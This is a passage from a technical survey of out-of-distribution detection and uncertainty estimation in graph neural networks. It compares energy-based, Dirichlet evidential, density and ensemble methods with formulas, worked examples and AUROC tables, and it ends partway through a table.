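Taking the median over a node's neighbours instead of the mean also limits the influence of an extreme neighbour. RAGNOR, from *Refining Norms* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025), does this with the length of each node's embedding rather than its energy. It standardises the lengths by subtracting the overall mean and dividing by the standard deviation, takes the median over each node's neighbours, and blends in information from nodes further away, which helps nodes with few links. It works on a trained network without retraining, and Gu and colleagues describe its detection as competitive with the alternatives or better.

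In the NODESAFE example, with neighbours at −1, −1, −1 and −25, the mean is −7 but the median is −1, so using the median would keep the outlier from distorting the node's score. It would not help an OOD node among ID neighbours whose mean and median are both −5, because the median resists misleading neighbours only when they are a minority.

EDBD, which Cai and colleagues describe in their survey, passes less energy along edges between nodes whose energies differ. An OOD node at −1 would then take little energy from neighbours at −5, but so would an ID node that happened to score −1, so their energies still wouldn't distinguish them.

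### UniGOD: distance and instability instead of energy

UniGOD drops energies altogether. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking One-Size-Fits-All*, argue that different shifts call for different geometries. Their network places nodes in a space whose curvature $\kappa$ it learns: flat, spherical (positive $\kappa$) or hyperbolic (negative $\kappa$, with room for branching, tree-like structure). On ogbn-arxiv, classes separated best at $\kappa \approx -1.89$ for the changed-structure test and at $\kappa \approx 0.15$ for left-out classes. The score for node $i$ is

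$$s(i) = s_d(i)\,\big(1 + \alpha\,s_u(i)\big)$$

where $s_d$ is the distance to the nearest class centre, measured along the curved space. For $s_u$, UniGOD simulates the node's path through the layers many times with random noise and measures how widely the paths scatter. Here $\alpha$ sets how much that scatter amplifies the distance.

UniGOD reached an AUROC of 94.1% on Cora's left-out classes, 92.6% on mixed features and 92.4% on changed structure. It scored 95% to 97% on Amazon-Photo and 88% to 91% on Twitch. The detectors GraphDE (95.6%) and EnergyDef (94.3%) scored higher on Cora's left-out classes. But GraphDE reached only 53.8% on changed structure, which again shows that a detector's result on one test is a poor guide to its results on others.

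Song and colleagues list a left-out-classes result for Twitch, although it has only two classes. Their introduction describes Spanish-language users as the "open-set" case, so that column may well refer to a region and not to a withheld class. Some of their averages also don't match their table entries. They print 90.2% for UniGOD, but the entries average 91.1%, and they print 79.1% for GNNSafe, but the entries average 77.0%.

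### The best figures so far

These results come from three set-ups that are not interchangeable, and the differences between GNNSafe's scores across them show how much the set-up matters. All values are AUROC in percent, with no outlier examples in training.

| Tested by | Detector | Twitch | ogbn-arxiv | Cora, structure | Cora, mixed features | Cora, left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
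| Wu and colleagues | GNNSafe | 66.8 | 71.1 | 87.5 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | NODESAFE | 90.0 | 72.4 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Ma and colleagues | GNNSafe | – | – | – | – | 87.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | GRASP | – | – | – | – | 93.5 |
| Song and colleagues | GNNSafe | 51.0 to 52.2 | – | 82.1 | 89.2 | 92.4 |
| Song and colleagues | UniGOD | 88.3 to 91.1 | – | 92.4 | 92.6 | 94.1 |

Yang and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' splits, so the first two rows are comparable. Ma and colleagues trained on three of Cora's classes with 180 labelled papers, and their GNNSafe result is five points below the original. On Twitch, Song and colleagues' rerun of GNNSafe is about 15 points below the original, and their example treats English-language users as in-distribution, whereas Wu and colleagues used German-language users. UniGOD's 91.1% and NODESAFE's 90.0% on Twitch therefore cannot be ranked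 against each other.

Detectors have little room to improve on Cora's left-out classes, where the better ones differ by only a point or two. Detection of the shift by year on ogbn-arxiv has improved little in comparison. Softmax confidence scored 63.9% there and NODESAFE 72.4%, and at a threshold that accepts 95% of the older papers, NODESAFE still fails to flag 84% of the newer ones.

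## Counting evidence: Dirichlet and density models

An energy score ranks nodes, but its value means little by itself. Exponentiating a node's logits gives one positive number per class, and Fuchsgruber and colleagues note in their GEBM paper that these numbers can be read as evidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which total 11.1. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same proportions but a total of about 245,000. The energy is minus the log of this total, so low energy means a lot of evidence. Evidential models are trained to output this evidence directly.

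### A prior plus pseudo-counts

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. Its density at the list $p = (p_1, \dots, p_C)$ is

$$\text{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) \propto \prod_{c} p_c^{\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \alpha_c = 1 + e_c$$

In $\alpha_c = 1 + e_c$, the 1 is the prior and $e_c$ is the number of observations of class $c$. With no observations, every list of probabilities is equally likely. By Bayes' rule for counted data, each observation of a class adds one to its $\alpha_c$. The expected probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c / S$, where $S$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_c$, and a larger $S$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that expectation.

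A test paper has no observed labels to count, so the network must estimate the $e_c$. These pseudo-counts, or evidence, need not be whole numbers.

Zhao and colleagues derive two uncertainties from them. Vacuity, the measure of missing evidence, is $C/S$. Dissonance, the measure of conflicting evidence, uses each class's share $b_c = e_c/S$:

$$\text{diss} = \sum_{i} b_i\,\bar{B}_i, \qquad \text{Bal}(b_i, b_j) = \frac{2\min(b_i, b_j)}{b_i + b_j}$$

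Here $\bar{B}_i$ is the average balance, Bal, between class $i$ and each of the other classes, weighted by their shares. The balance is 1 when two classes have equal evidence and 0 when one of them has none. For three classes:

| Evidence | Expected probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (50, 50, 50) | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
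| (150, 0, 0) | 0.99 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The entropy of the expected probabilities is the same in the first two rows, although the model has little or no evidence about one node and plenty of conflicting evidence about the other. Zhao and colleagues prove that vacuity and dissonance never add up to more than 1, so no node can score high on both.

### Evidence from nearby labels

Zhao and colleagues take a first estimate of the counts from the links alone. In their graph-based kernel Dirichlet estimation (GKDE), every labelled node adds evidence for its own class to the other nodes. The amount depends on $d$, the number of links on the shortest path between the two:

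$$g(d) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a labelled node one link away adds 0.24 to a node's evidence count, and one three links away adds 0.004. So if node $A$ is at least as far as node $B$ from every labelled node, $A$ has at least as much vacuity as $B$.

GKDE ignores node features, so it cannot detect nodes whose features are corrupted. In *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, Damke and Hüllermeier (2024) added Gaussian noise to the features of some nodes in six graphs. GKDE's evidence detected these nodes with an AUROC of 48% to 51%, which is about chance.

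Zhao and colleagues' full model, S-BGCN-T-K, uses GKDE only to guide training. A GCN outputs counts through a ReLU instead of the softmax. Its loss combines the squared error of the predicted probabilities with penalties for differing from the GKDE distribution and from the probabilities of an ordinary trained GCN, the "teacher". Vacuity from this model detected left-out classes with an AUROC of 87.6% on Cora and 84.8% on CiteSeer, compared with 80.7% and 70.8% for the softmax entropy of a plain GCN.

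On Amazon-Photo, the kernel accounted for almost the whole gain. Vacuity scored 93.4% with it and 64.0% without it. The kernel made almost no difference to finding wrong predictions on Cora, where dissonance scored 82.4% with it and 82.5% without it.

Testing on classes left out of training favours a kernel based on graph distance, because nodes from those classes tend to lie far from labelled ones. However, the kernel would assign plenty of evidence to a paper on a new topic if that paper cited several labelled papers.

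### Graph Posterior Network

GPN takes its evidence from the features and uses the links only afterwards. Stadler and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. A small neural network turns each node's features into a short vector $z$, without using the links.
2. For each class $c$, a normalising flow estimates the density $P(z \mid c)$ of that class at $z$. A normalising flow is an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, so that the density can be computed exactly.
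3. The density becomes a pseudo-count, $\beta_c = N\,P(z \mid c)\,P(c)$, where $N$ is a fixed "certainty budget" and $P(c)$ is the share of class $c$.
4. Personalised PageRank, a version of PageRank in which every jump returns to the node in question, spreads the counts. It weights every other node by how often the walker is there. The node's new counts are the weighted average $\sum_u \Pi_{vu}\,\beta_c^{(u)}$.
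5. Adding the prior gives the Dirichlet distribution, $\alpha_c = 1 + \beta_c$.

The total of the $\alpha_c$ measures epistemic certainty, and the entropy of the expected probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose that a paper's features are noise, so its own counts are (0, 0), while its neighbours all have (20, 1). If the paper itself gets 20% of the PageRank weight and its neighbours get the rest, the spread counts are (16, 0.8). With the prior they become (17, 1.8), and the paper is assigned to the first class with a probability of 0.90. The noise adds no evidence for a wrong class to the neighbours' counts. But the paper now has 16.8 counts, not far below the 21 of an ordinary paper, so the anomaly is clear only in the counts from before step 4.

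These steps make GPN satisfy the three axioms that Stadler and colleagues set out. Far from the training features, every density falls towards zero, so a node without neighbours keeps only the prior. Averaging the counts across linked nodes makes a node more certain when its neighbours are more certain, and spreads its counts more evenly across classes when its neighbours favour different ones.

The second and third axioms assume homophily, because both treat a link as a reason to expect similar labels and similar uncertainty. Under them, a model becomes more certain about a paper in an obscure field just because it cites famous papers in a familiar one. The proof of the first axiom covers only features multiplied by an ever larger factor, which is more like a corrupted record than a paper on a new subject.

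Step 4 averages the counts, so a paper with a hundred familiar neighbours gets no more evidence than a paper with one.

### What GPN detected

The table gives AUROC in percent for GPN's epistemic score, computed before step 4 (own features) or after it (with neighbours). The middle column shows the best result among five other methods, including an ensemble, the energy score and a GKDE-based GCN.

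| Graph | Left-out classes: own features | Left-out classes: with neighbours | Left-out classes: best other method | Gaussian noise: own features | Gaussian noise: with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 81.0 | 86.3 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 56.5 |
| Amazon-Photo | 76.6 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 62.2 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 95.5 | 55.9 |

Neither version works for every shift, and someone who doesn't know which shift to expect can't tell which version to use. Fuchsgruber and colleagues give this as their reason for combining several energies into one score in GEBM.

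GPN's advantage was much larger when many nodes were noisy at once. GPN's accuracy fell by less than 5% with Gaussian noise in 80% of CoraML's papers, and its average evidence dropped as the share of noisy papers grew. The ordinary models' predictions became more certain while their accuracy fell sharply.

Stadler and colleagues also looked at which real CoraML papers had the least evidence from their own features. Many had very short or odd abstracts, such as a technical report number with a date, or a quotation. When evidence from neighbours was included, 78 of the 100 most uncertain papers were outside the largest connected component of the graph. So GPN's score is good at finding damaged records and isolated papers, which are useful to flag but are not new topics.

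Stadler and colleagues give no guarantee for OOD data close to the training data. They note that the desired behaviour there is unclear, since a model might be expected either to cope with a small shift or to flag it. Because the encoder in step 1 learns to keep information that helps classification, the density estimate may also miss unusual features of a paper that have no bearing on its class.

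### When neighbours disagree

If a node has two equally weighted neighbours, one with counts (10, 0) and the other with (0, 10), GPN averages the counts to (5, 5). Adding the prior gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (6, 6), which is a fairly confident prediction that the two classes are equally likely.

Damke and Hüllermeier propose averaging the distributions instead of the counts, a rule called linear opinion pooling. The result is a mixture with one peak near "almost certainly the first class" and another near "almost certainly the second". Their model, GPN-LOP (LOP-GPN in the original), is otherwise the same as GPN. The table compares the results of the two rules with those for a node that has no evidence. It gives the variance of the first class's probability, and the uncertainties, in bits, come from splitting the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

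| | GPN: pooled counts | GPN-LOP: mixture | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected probabilities | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.019 | 0.179 | 0.083 |
| Aleatoric | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Epistemic | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The mixture's variance is about nine times larger. The same conflict is almost entirely aleatoric under GPN and mostly epistemic under GPN-LOP.

Stadler and colleagues defend GPN's treatment of conflicting information from the neighbourhood as aleatoric because they consider the conflict irreducible. Damke and Hüllermeier argue that this depends on how the graph grows. In the Barabási–Albert model, a standard model of growing networks, a node's expected number of links rises with the square root of the graph's size, so a paper with 4 links in a graph of 10,000 papers would have about 8 when the graph reaches 40,000. If the graph is homophilous, most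 of the new neighbours share the paper's class and outnumber any that conflict. The conflict would then be epistemic, because more data would resolve it. GPN's reading would be right for a molecule, where an atom never gains neighbours.

This argument works well for a paper with one stray citation, but less well for a paper that lies between two fields, because its new neighbours would come from both and the split would persist however large the graph became. With one neighbour on each side, the two cases look the same, so it seems better to call the conflict epistemic until many more neighbours, say fifty, have split evenly, when aleatoric is the better label. Neither model makes this distinction, because both use weights that sum to one and so give the same result for one neighbour on each side as for 25.

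The last column of the table shows another problem. Under the entropy split, a node with no evidence has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.28 bits, less than half that of the conflicted node. Damke and Hüllermeier suspect that this ordering is why GPN-LOP's accuracy dropped on three graphs when they kept only the nodes with the lowest epistemic uncertainty. It may also explain why, on CoraML's left-out classes, the entropy-based epistemic score had an AUROC of 45%, while the score based on total counts reached 85%.

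### Letting the network learn how to pool

Since one rarely knows in advance whether conflicts in a graph are reducible, *CUQ-GNN* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024) leaves the pooling to the network. It runs an ordinary GNN first and estimates the class densities on its output, so neighbours exchange features before the model counts evidence. Two conflicting neighbours can then produce a representation that is unlike either class and gets little evidence. However, none of GPN's guarantees carries over.

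CUQ-PPR mixes the neighbours' representations with personalised PageRank, and two other versions use GCN and GAT layers. The next table gives AUROC in percent from Damke and Hüllermeier's tests. For the three evidential models, the score is the differential entropy of the predicted distribution, a measure of its spread, with neighbours included. APPNP is a plain GNN that propagates class probabilities by PageRank, as GPN does with counts, and its score is the entropy of its prediction.

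| Graph | Left-out classes: APPNP | GPN | GPN-LOP | CUQ-PPR | Gaussian noise: APPNP | GPN | GPN-LOP | CUQ-PPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 87.5 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 13.3 | 75.7 | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| CiteSeer | 85.8 | 80.6 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 23.8 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 94.7 |
| PubMed | 69.4 | 73.6 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 11.0 | 76.4 | 91.8 | 93.0 |
| Amazon-Photo | 75.1 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 72.7 | 13.2 | 63.6 | 95.7 | 89.4 |
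| Amazon-Computers | 79.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 66.2 | 15.6 | 65.9 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 64.5 | 68.8 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 42.6 | 69.9 | 92.4 | 93.3 |

Counting evidence brings modest gains at best for left-out classes, and on CiteSeer the plain network did better than all three evidential models. With noisy features, APPNP was far below chance, so it was more confident about the noisy nodes than about the ordinary ones. All the evidential models avoided this. These rankings depend on the score as well as the model, as Meneghini and colleagues also found in their own runs on PubMed.

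The comparison may be unfair to GPN. Under Gaussian noise on CoraML, Damke and Hüllermeier report an accuracy of 17.9% for GPN and 81.7% for GPN-LOP, and conclude that only GPN-LOP stays accurate. Stadler and colleagues had reported 81.5% for GPN on noisy papers. Damke and Hüllermeier ran GPN with two different ways of weighting neighbours, and the accuracies under noise agree to the last digit on all six graphs. This would be unlikely if the neighbours influenced the predictions, so the model probably gave every noisy node the same class, perhaps because of a numerical failure. On ogbn-arxiv, their GPN classified only 55% of ordinary papers correctly, compared with 74% in the original paper.

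CUQ-PPR classified 74% of the ordinary ogbn-arxiv papers correctly. Under Gaussian noise on CoraML, its accuracy was 27%, because the noise enters the mixture before the density step can discount it. CUQ-PPR can therefore flag a node with corrupted features but cannot classify it from its neighbours, which GPN was designed to do.

### Probes on a trained network

GPN and CUQ-GNN have to be trained from scratch. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, attach a small network to a GNN that someone has already trained. This evidential probe (EPN) has two layers. It reads a node's hidden representation and outputs one number, the total evidence $e$. The frozen GNN supplies the class probabilities $\tilde{p}$, and together they give

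$$\alpha = (C + e)\,\tilde{p}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{C + e}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $u$ is the vacuity. The predictions themselves don't change.

Training the probe with the usual evidential loss fails. This loss is the average of $-\ln p_y$ over the Dirichlet distribution, where $y$ is the true class. With $\tilde{p}$ fixed, it always falls as the distribution becomes more concentrated. If the GNN gives the true class a probability of 0.9 in a two-class problem, the loss is 0.138 at $e = 0$ and 0.106 at $e = 100$, and it approaches 0.105 as $e$ grows. The loss therefore pushes evidence up for every training node and has no term that pushes it down for unfamiliar nodes. Yu and colleagues prove that a probe can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss while giving every node the same evidence, regardless of the input.

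GPN's loss has a similar weakness, which Stadler and colleagues counter with a term that rewards spread-out distributions. The strength of that term and the certainty budget $N$ are design choices, so 17 pseudo-counts can't be read as evidence from 17 labelled papers. Damke and Hüllermeier therefore use evidence only to rank nodes.

Yu and colleagues add two penalties to the probe's loss, for all nodes in the graph, with or without labels. One, called ICE, ties the probe's last hidden layer to the class-wise counts $\alpha$, so that the layer has to keep the classes apart. The other, PCL, depends on the GNN's confidence $r$:

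$$\big(\max(0,\,100 - e)\big)^2 + \frac{1-r}{r}\,\big(\max(0,\,e)\big)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e = 100\,r$, so the second penalty alone would train the probe to output 100 times the softmax confidence, which gives the same node ranking as softmax. Any gain over softmax must come from the other terms or from how the small probe smooths its target.

Yu and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight citation, co-author and co-purchase graphs, with five choices of left-out classes on each. The table shows average ranks, where 1 is best. EPN-reg is the probe with both penalties, and "direct counts" is a GCN that outputs counts itself and averages its vacuity over neighbours.

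| Method | Left-out classes | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| EPN-reg | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Direct counts, averaged | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| GKDE-based GCN | 5.8 | 12.6 |
| GPN | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| GNNSafe | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| Ensemble | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Energy | 9.1 | 13.0 |
| EPN without penalties | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| Softmax confidence | 9.7 | 5.4 |

Rank tables don't show how large the differences are, and Yu and colleagues say that all the models were close at detecting wrong predictions. Still, the probe without penalties was best at finding errors and among the worst at finding new classes. On ogbn-arxiv, the penalties raised its AUROC for detecting left-out classes from about 67% to 84%, with the PCL penalty adding the last 7 points. The GKDE-based GCN ranked near the top on four graphs and last on Coauthor-CS.

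GPN took about 75 times as long to train on ogbn-arxiv as the probe. The probe's time probably excludes training the original GNN, since the plain GCN alone took about 15 times as long as the probe.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a probe trained with the ICE penalty alone can separate familiar from unfamiliar nodes. The proof assumes two familiar classes that are very far apart, with the unfamiliar nodes exactly halfway between them. An ordinary classifier already has low confidence at that point, so softmax confidence would also work in the case the theorem covers.

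### Training the energy itself: DeGEM

The density models above estimate how common a node's representation is among the training nodes of each class, which the energy score of an ordinary classifier does not measure. *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a toy dataset of eight clusters in the plane, where the energy from classification logits does not trace the clusters.

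Their method, DeGEM, trains an energy function as a density model. The loss is the average energy of real data minus the average energy of samples drawn from the model itself. The samples come from a random walk that drifts towards low energy:

$$\tilde{h} \leftarrow \tilde{h} - \lambda\,\nabla E(\tilde{h}) + \text{noise}$$

If the model wrongly assigns low energy to a region with no data, the walk ends up there, and the loss raises the energy of that region. GNNSafe has no such correction.

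Sampling directly on a graph is impractical because each sample would have to include a made-up node and all its made-up neighbours. DeGEM avoids this with a graph encoder that turns each node and its surroundings into one vector $h$, and it runs the random walk among these vectors. The encoder learns partly from the class labels and partly by distinguishing real nodes from nodes with shuffled features. It also keeps separate features for each distance from the node, from zero to several links away, and combines them at the end.

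DeGEM doesn't average energies along links. Chen and colleagues report that it improves average AUROC over the previous best methods by 6.71% on homophilic graphs and 20.29% on heterophilic ones, without any outlier examples in training. In the same tests, existing detectors built for graphs did worse on heterophilic graphs than detectors that ignore the links. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' result for GNNSafe and suggests that much of the 20.29% gain comes from dropping the averaging, which does harm on heterophilic graphs. Unlike the Dirichlet models, though, DeGEM gives a single score for unfamiliarity and doesn't measure ambiguity separately.

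### Density on heterophilic graphs

Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, ask which of a GNN's layers a density estimate should use. In an ordinary network, each layer sees only the output of the one before, so information about the label can be lost from layer to layer but never gained. In a GNN, each layer also brings in nodes one step further away. With $Y$ the label and $Z^{(i)}$ the node's representation after layer $i$, they derive

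$$I(Y; Z^{(i+1)}) = I(Y; Z^{(i)}) - \Delta_{-} + \Delta_{+}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $\Delta_{+}$ is the information that newly reached neighbours add, and $\Delta_{-}$ is the information that processing loses. $\Delta_{-}$ can be negative because a node may recover information from its neighbours that its own representation had dropped.

On a homophilic graph, neighbours mostly repeat the information in a node's own features, so $\Delta_{+}$ shrinks with depth. On a heterophilic graph, each layer can add different information, and a density estimated only on the last layer misses some of it.

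On a forum where fraudsters mostly contact honest users, many accounts have honest-looking profiles, and many are surrounded by honest users who have little to do with each other, but few accounts have both traits. Separate densities for each layer would miss such an account, while a joint density over both layers could flag it. The same reasoning applies to the text swaps in Wang and colleagues' TextTopoOOD.

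Joint latent density estimation (JLDE) combines a node's representations from all layers and estimates their joint density from nearest neighbours. Roughly, a node is unfamiliar if even the closest known nodes are far away in this joint space. The method works on an already trained GNN and doesn't spread scores along links. Fuchsgruber and colleagues report state-of-the-art epistemic uncertainty estimates on heterophilic graphs across several datasets, shifts and types of GNN. On homophilic graphs, JLDE matched other methods that work on any trained GNN, including ones that exploit homophily.

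DeGEM and JLDE keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours' until the density step, and drop the averaging over neighbours that GPN and GNNSafe depend on. This seems to lower performance only slightly on homophilic graphs. Averaging still has an advantage when a node's own features are corrupted but its neighbours' are intact, since the neighbours' evidence can correct the prediction.

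## Disagreement between several models

Energy scores and evidence counts come from a single network. The entropy split, by contrast, needs several predictions for the same node, because epistemic uncertainty is the amount by which they disagree. Three standard methods produce these predictions, and all three were first used on ordinary neural networks:

- **Dropout at test time.** Dropout sets a random share of a network's hidden values to zero at each training step, and users normally switch it off afterwards. If it stays on, each run gives a slightly different prediction. Twenty runs are typical.
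- **Bayesian GNNs.** These learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Each prediction uses a fresh draw of all the weights.
- **Deep ensembles.** The members, usually five, differ only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training.

In each case, the final prediction is the average of the class probabilities. When the model predicts a number, each member $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the total variance splits in a similar way:

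$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If two ensemble members predict speeds of 50 and 60 km/h, each with a variance of 16, the aleatoric variance is 16 and the epistemic variance is 25.

In *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024) note that Bayesian methods often lose accuracy and struggle to beat deep ensembles, which have become the default. Some variants of these ensembles train the members on bootstrapped graphs, and others keep the members' predictions as a set instead of averaging them.

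### What an ensemble adds on a graph

Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, compared single GNNs with ensembles of five on eight datasets, seven of which are in the table. They repeated each experiment ten times. The likelihood gain is how much more probability the ensemble gives a typical test label, calculated from the average NLLs. For the last three datasets the model predicts a number, so the ECE column gives a similar measure based on how often the true value falls inside the predicted intervals.

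| Dataset | NLL, single | NLL, ensemble | Likelihood gain | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.612 | 0.600 | 1.2% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| CiteSeer | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Tolokers2 (crowd workers) | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| MolHIV (molecules) | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Artnetviews | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Chameleon (heterophilic) | 0.868 | 0.749 | 12.6% | 13.7% | 26.6% |
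| QM9, 5% sample (molecules) | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3.0% | 56.8% | 59.5% |

In the image-recognition studies that made ensembles popular, the gain was about 20%. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results as ensembles of five.

Ensembling hardly changed the ECE on Cora and CiteSeer. The largest average probability can never exceed the average of the members' largest probabilities, so averaging can't raise confidence above the members' average. GNNs on citation graphs are usually under-confident, and averaging can't give them the higher confidence they need. Scaling the logits by a single temperature can raise confidence and needs only one network.

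Vieira and colleagues then traced the source of the small gains. For classification, the ensemble's NLL is never higher than the average NLL of its members, and the gap between the two grows as the members disagree more. If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true class, their average NLL is 1.20 and the ensemble's is 0.69. If they assign 0.82 and 0.78, the gap is only 0.0003. The measured gap was close to zero on every classification dataset.

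For the datasets with numerical targets, one experiment combined the ensemble's average prediction with the variance of one randomly chosen member. On Artnetviews and QM9 this did about as well as the full ensemble, so the ensemble's gain came from slightly better predictions, not from better estimates of their error. On Chameleon, the variance mattered somewhat more.

The epistemic part of the uncertainty was small throughout, and for classification it rarely exceeded a tenth of the maximum possible entropy. Vieira and colleagues call this epistemic collapse. A network built from the members' averaged weights generally did worse than a single member, so the members have different weights even though they compute nearly the same function.

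### A constant guess beats the ensemble on PEMS

The eighth dataset, PEMS, is a road network on which the models fill in missing traffic speeds. The nodes have no useful features, so the models receive the known speeds as input. RMSE measures the typical size of the error.

| Method | NLL | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single GCN | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five GCNs | 2.39 | 13.6 |
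| Bayesian GCN | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Graph Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble's predictions are closer to the true speeds than those of a constant guess, which predicts the mean and variance of the training speeds for every node. But the ensemble gives a typical test speed only about a third of the probability density that the constant guess does, because its predicted variances are too small. For an error of 1, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 1.42 if the predicted standard deviation is 1, and 2.23 if it is 0.5.

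A Gaussian process treats the speeds at all nodes as jointly normal, with higher covariance between nodes that are close on the graph, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the measured nodes. The ensemble's uncertainty, by contrast, was low everywhere and sometimes highest at the training nodes. The PEMS traffic data suit a Gaussian process because speeds vary smoothly along roads, and they differ from a citation graph with rich word features. The Bayesian GCN's advantage over the constant guess is also smaller than its variation between runs.

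### Ensembles under shift

Vieira and colleagues tested covariate shift on their two largest node-level datasets with a density split that reversed the one used by Bazhenov and colleagues. They trained on the nodes with the lowest clustering coefficients and tested on those with the highest. On Artnetviews, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, and on Tolokers2 its average precision fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Yet the ensemble's likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3% on Artnetviews and below 1% on Tolokers2.

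Ensembles did better in a test on whole graphs by Trivedi and colleagues. They turned images of handwritten digits into graphs of small image patches, then trained on upright digits and tested on rotated ones. At a rotation of 40 degrees, an ensemble reduced ECE from 24.5% to 18.5%. However, these graphs came from images, where ensembles are known to work.

### Why the members agree

Vieira and colleagues explain the collapse with a bound for node-level tasks. It measures how much a set of predictions $z$ varies between neighbours by the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences over all links:

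$$\mathcal{E}(z) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} (z_i - z_j)^2$$

The argument has four steps:

1. Message passing makes neighbours' predictions similar, so assume that the members' average energy is at most some budget $\rho$.
2. Members fit the training labels, so their predictions there agree. Any predictions that fit these labels need at least a certain energy, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$.
3. The average energy of the members' deviations from their mean equals the members' average energy minus the energy of the mean. It is therefore at most $\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}$.
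4. The deviations are zero at the training nodes and change little along links, so they can't become large elsewhere unless some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

If the members fit the training labels exactly, the result is

$$V_{\text{epi}} \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

where $V_{\text{epi}}$ is the variance between members, summed over all nodes. $\lambda_U$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the part of the graph Laplacian (the link counts on the diagonal minus the adjacency matrix) that belongs to the unlabelled nodes. It is small when they are poorly connected to labelled ones.

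For an unlabelled node linked to two training nodes with labels 0 and 1, the smoothest prediction is 0.5, with an energy of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. An ensemble member that predicts $0.5 + \delta$ has an energy of $0.5 + 2\delta^2$. If the members' average energy is 0.52, the variance of $\delta$ can be at most 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1). With a chain of nine unlabelled nodes between the two training nodes, $\lambda_U$ falls from 2 to about 0.1, and the same 0.02 of energy above the minimum allows about twenty times the total variance.

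Disagreement between ensemble members can fail to flag out-of-distribution nodes when predictions are smooth over the graph. A paper from a new field that cites several labelled papers is well connected to the training nodes, so the members must nearly agree about it, even though none of them was trained on papers from its field.

### What the bound does not cover

The proof requires at least one labelled node in every connected component of the graph. Without one, the members' predictions on that component can differ by any constant without changing the energy. Citation graphs contain small groups of papers cut off from the rest, and the bound does not limit disagreement in any group without a labelled node.

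It is also only an upper limit. A heterophilic graph may require predictions that change sharply between neighbours, which can raise $\rho$ and allow the members to disagree more, though they need not. Vieira and colleagues consider this greater room for disagreement a plausible reason for the larger gain on Chameleon. The theory does not guarantee a small $\rho$ either. A GCN's energy is known to shrink with each layer if the weights are not too large, but the size of the weights depends on training.

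The bound does not account for how training works, so it cannot explain why a Bayesian GCN did much better than an ensemble of GCNs on PEMS. It also does not apply to whole-graph tasks, although ensembles gained little on molecules too.

The bound limits how large the disagreement can be, but not how it ranks the nodes. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so even tiny disagreements could separate OOD nodes from in-distribution nodes well.

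### Detecting OOD nodes with ensembles

According to Vieira and colleagues, some earlier studies found ensembles hard to beat, while others found them barely distinguishable from a single model. Detection results are also mixed. Ensembles were the best of six methods on two of Bazhenov and colleagues' structural splits, but Yu and colleagues ranked them only slightly above softmax confidence for detecting left-out classes.

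*A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* evaluates dropout with 20 runs and ensembles of five GCNs on Wu and colleagues' tests. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Shift | GNNSafe | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
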